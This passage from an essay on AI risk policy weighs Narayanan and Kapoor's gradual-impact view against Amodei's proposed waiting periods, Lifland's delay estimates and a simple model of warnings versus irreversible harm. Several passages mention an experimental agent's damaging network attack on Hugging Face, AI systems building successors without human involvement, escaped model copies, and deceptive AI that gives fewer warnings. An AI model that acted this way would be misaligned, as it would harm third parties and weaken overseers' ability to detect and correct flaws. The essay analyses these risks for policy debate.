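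Narayanan thinks people who worry about speed confuse several things. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he wrote that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from faster progress, and further still from AI systems rapidly improving themselves. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software somewhat faster but still need human engineers, and it's unclear whether users are much better off. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some work between the well-defined tasks is hard to specify, and he thinks this is good for safety.

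He makes one large exception. He writes that if AI systems could build their own successors with no human involvement, the balance that keeps people in control could break. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he also said that his framework holds "unless and until" something like this causes a sudden change. He and Amodei both want governments to regulate this closed loop, but they disagree about how close it is.

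Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a critical level, on which Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one from 2025 with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, there will be many moderately dangerous attempts to learn from, rather than a single decisive one.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can cause harm before any customer uses it. The model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gave no protection against it. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI's risks come mainly from its use, at least for agents with access to a computer network. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was small. Amodei accepts that, but argues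 that the same behaviour from more capable agents could have been catastrophic.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A slow start could be followed by either steady or accelerating growth, and the first few years may look much the same in both cases.

The slowness of institutions can also both help and hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor think it delays AI's effects, because companies take years to reorganise, while Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it delays governments' response. Both are probably right. A long lag is tolerable if companies take longer to hand dangerous tasks to AI than governments and developers take to make those tasks safe, but there is no general reason to expect this.

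Central updates also have a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when many products rely on the same model, a single flaw can expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Windows. Every customer has the flaw at least until the developer learns of it. The developer also can't update a stolen or escaped copy of the model.

Better tools for finding flaws may help less with alignment than with ordinary software. When an AI model reports a memory error, a programmer can run the exploit to check it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and testing the powder could kill him. People may be in the same position when two AI systems disagree about whether a third has an alignment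 flaw that would appear only once it had the power to do great harm.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

People who think the lag is too long also disagree about the remedy. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, during which the developer couldn't use it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day period on its own.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60–90 day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The automation of nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later than it otherwise would. A 14-day wait would postpone these by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the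 middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on his group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Even so, the time gained is short compared with software's lags, which have lasted years.

Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence. He doubts that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take that time alone, so he wants AI companies to pause research while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

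The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to slowing down without also stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei had seemed to suggest slowing to 50 km/h, but Häggström thought the 14-day offer was more like slowing to 85.

Suppose that each doubling of capability, rather than each year, carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss. The chance of getting through 18 doublings is then 0.99¹⁸, or 83%, whether they take six years or twelve, so a slower pace by itself only postpones the danger. If developers use the extra years to cut the chance of loss per doubling to 0.5%, the chance of getting through rises to 91%. Amodei's case therefore depends on how much alignment research can achieve in a year or two, and there isn't much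 evidence about that.

### Three quantities that would settle the question

The growth rate of harm is the easiest of the three to observe. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key measure to track, and they wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption for consequential tasks. After the Hugging Face attack, it is just as important to track what access developers give their own experimental agents, but outsiders know much less about that.

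Whether a long lag is tolerable also depends on how much of the harm can be reversed. Most software damage is at least partly repairable, since companies can restore files from backups and replace machines, though they can't make stolen secrets secret again. An AI developer can undo a bad chatbot update almost completely, but may be unable to undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded, and nobody can bring back people killed in an AI-assisted attack. The more of an AI system's possible harm is irreversible, the less a fast repair afterwards helps.

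The outcome also depends on whether someone notices a flaw before it does serious harm. Suppose a flaw causes minor, noticeable incidents at a rate of *a* per year and irreversible harm at a rate of *b* per year, both at random. The chance that a minor incident comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the developer then takes *L* years to correct the flaw, the chance of no irreversible harm in that time is e^(−*bL*). The product of the two is the chance that the correction comes before any irreversible harm. The table assumes that *b* is 0.1, or one irreversible harm every ten years on average.

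| Minor incidents | Correction takes two months | Correction takes six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 97% | 54% |
| 1 every ten years | 49% | 27% |

When a flaw gives frequent warnings, correcting it quickly makes it fairly safe, but taking six years loses most of that benefit. The flaws that OpenAI fixed quickly, such as flattery, gave many warnings. If a flaw causes minor incidents as rarely as irreversible harm, the chance of fixing it before the irreversible harm is at most 50%, however quickly the developer can act.

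Deception by an AI system would reduce the number of warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers have an advantage over a deceptive system because they can examine its internal workings, and that better AI will also be better at detecting deception. They add that the advantage depends on how much developers invest in these techniques.
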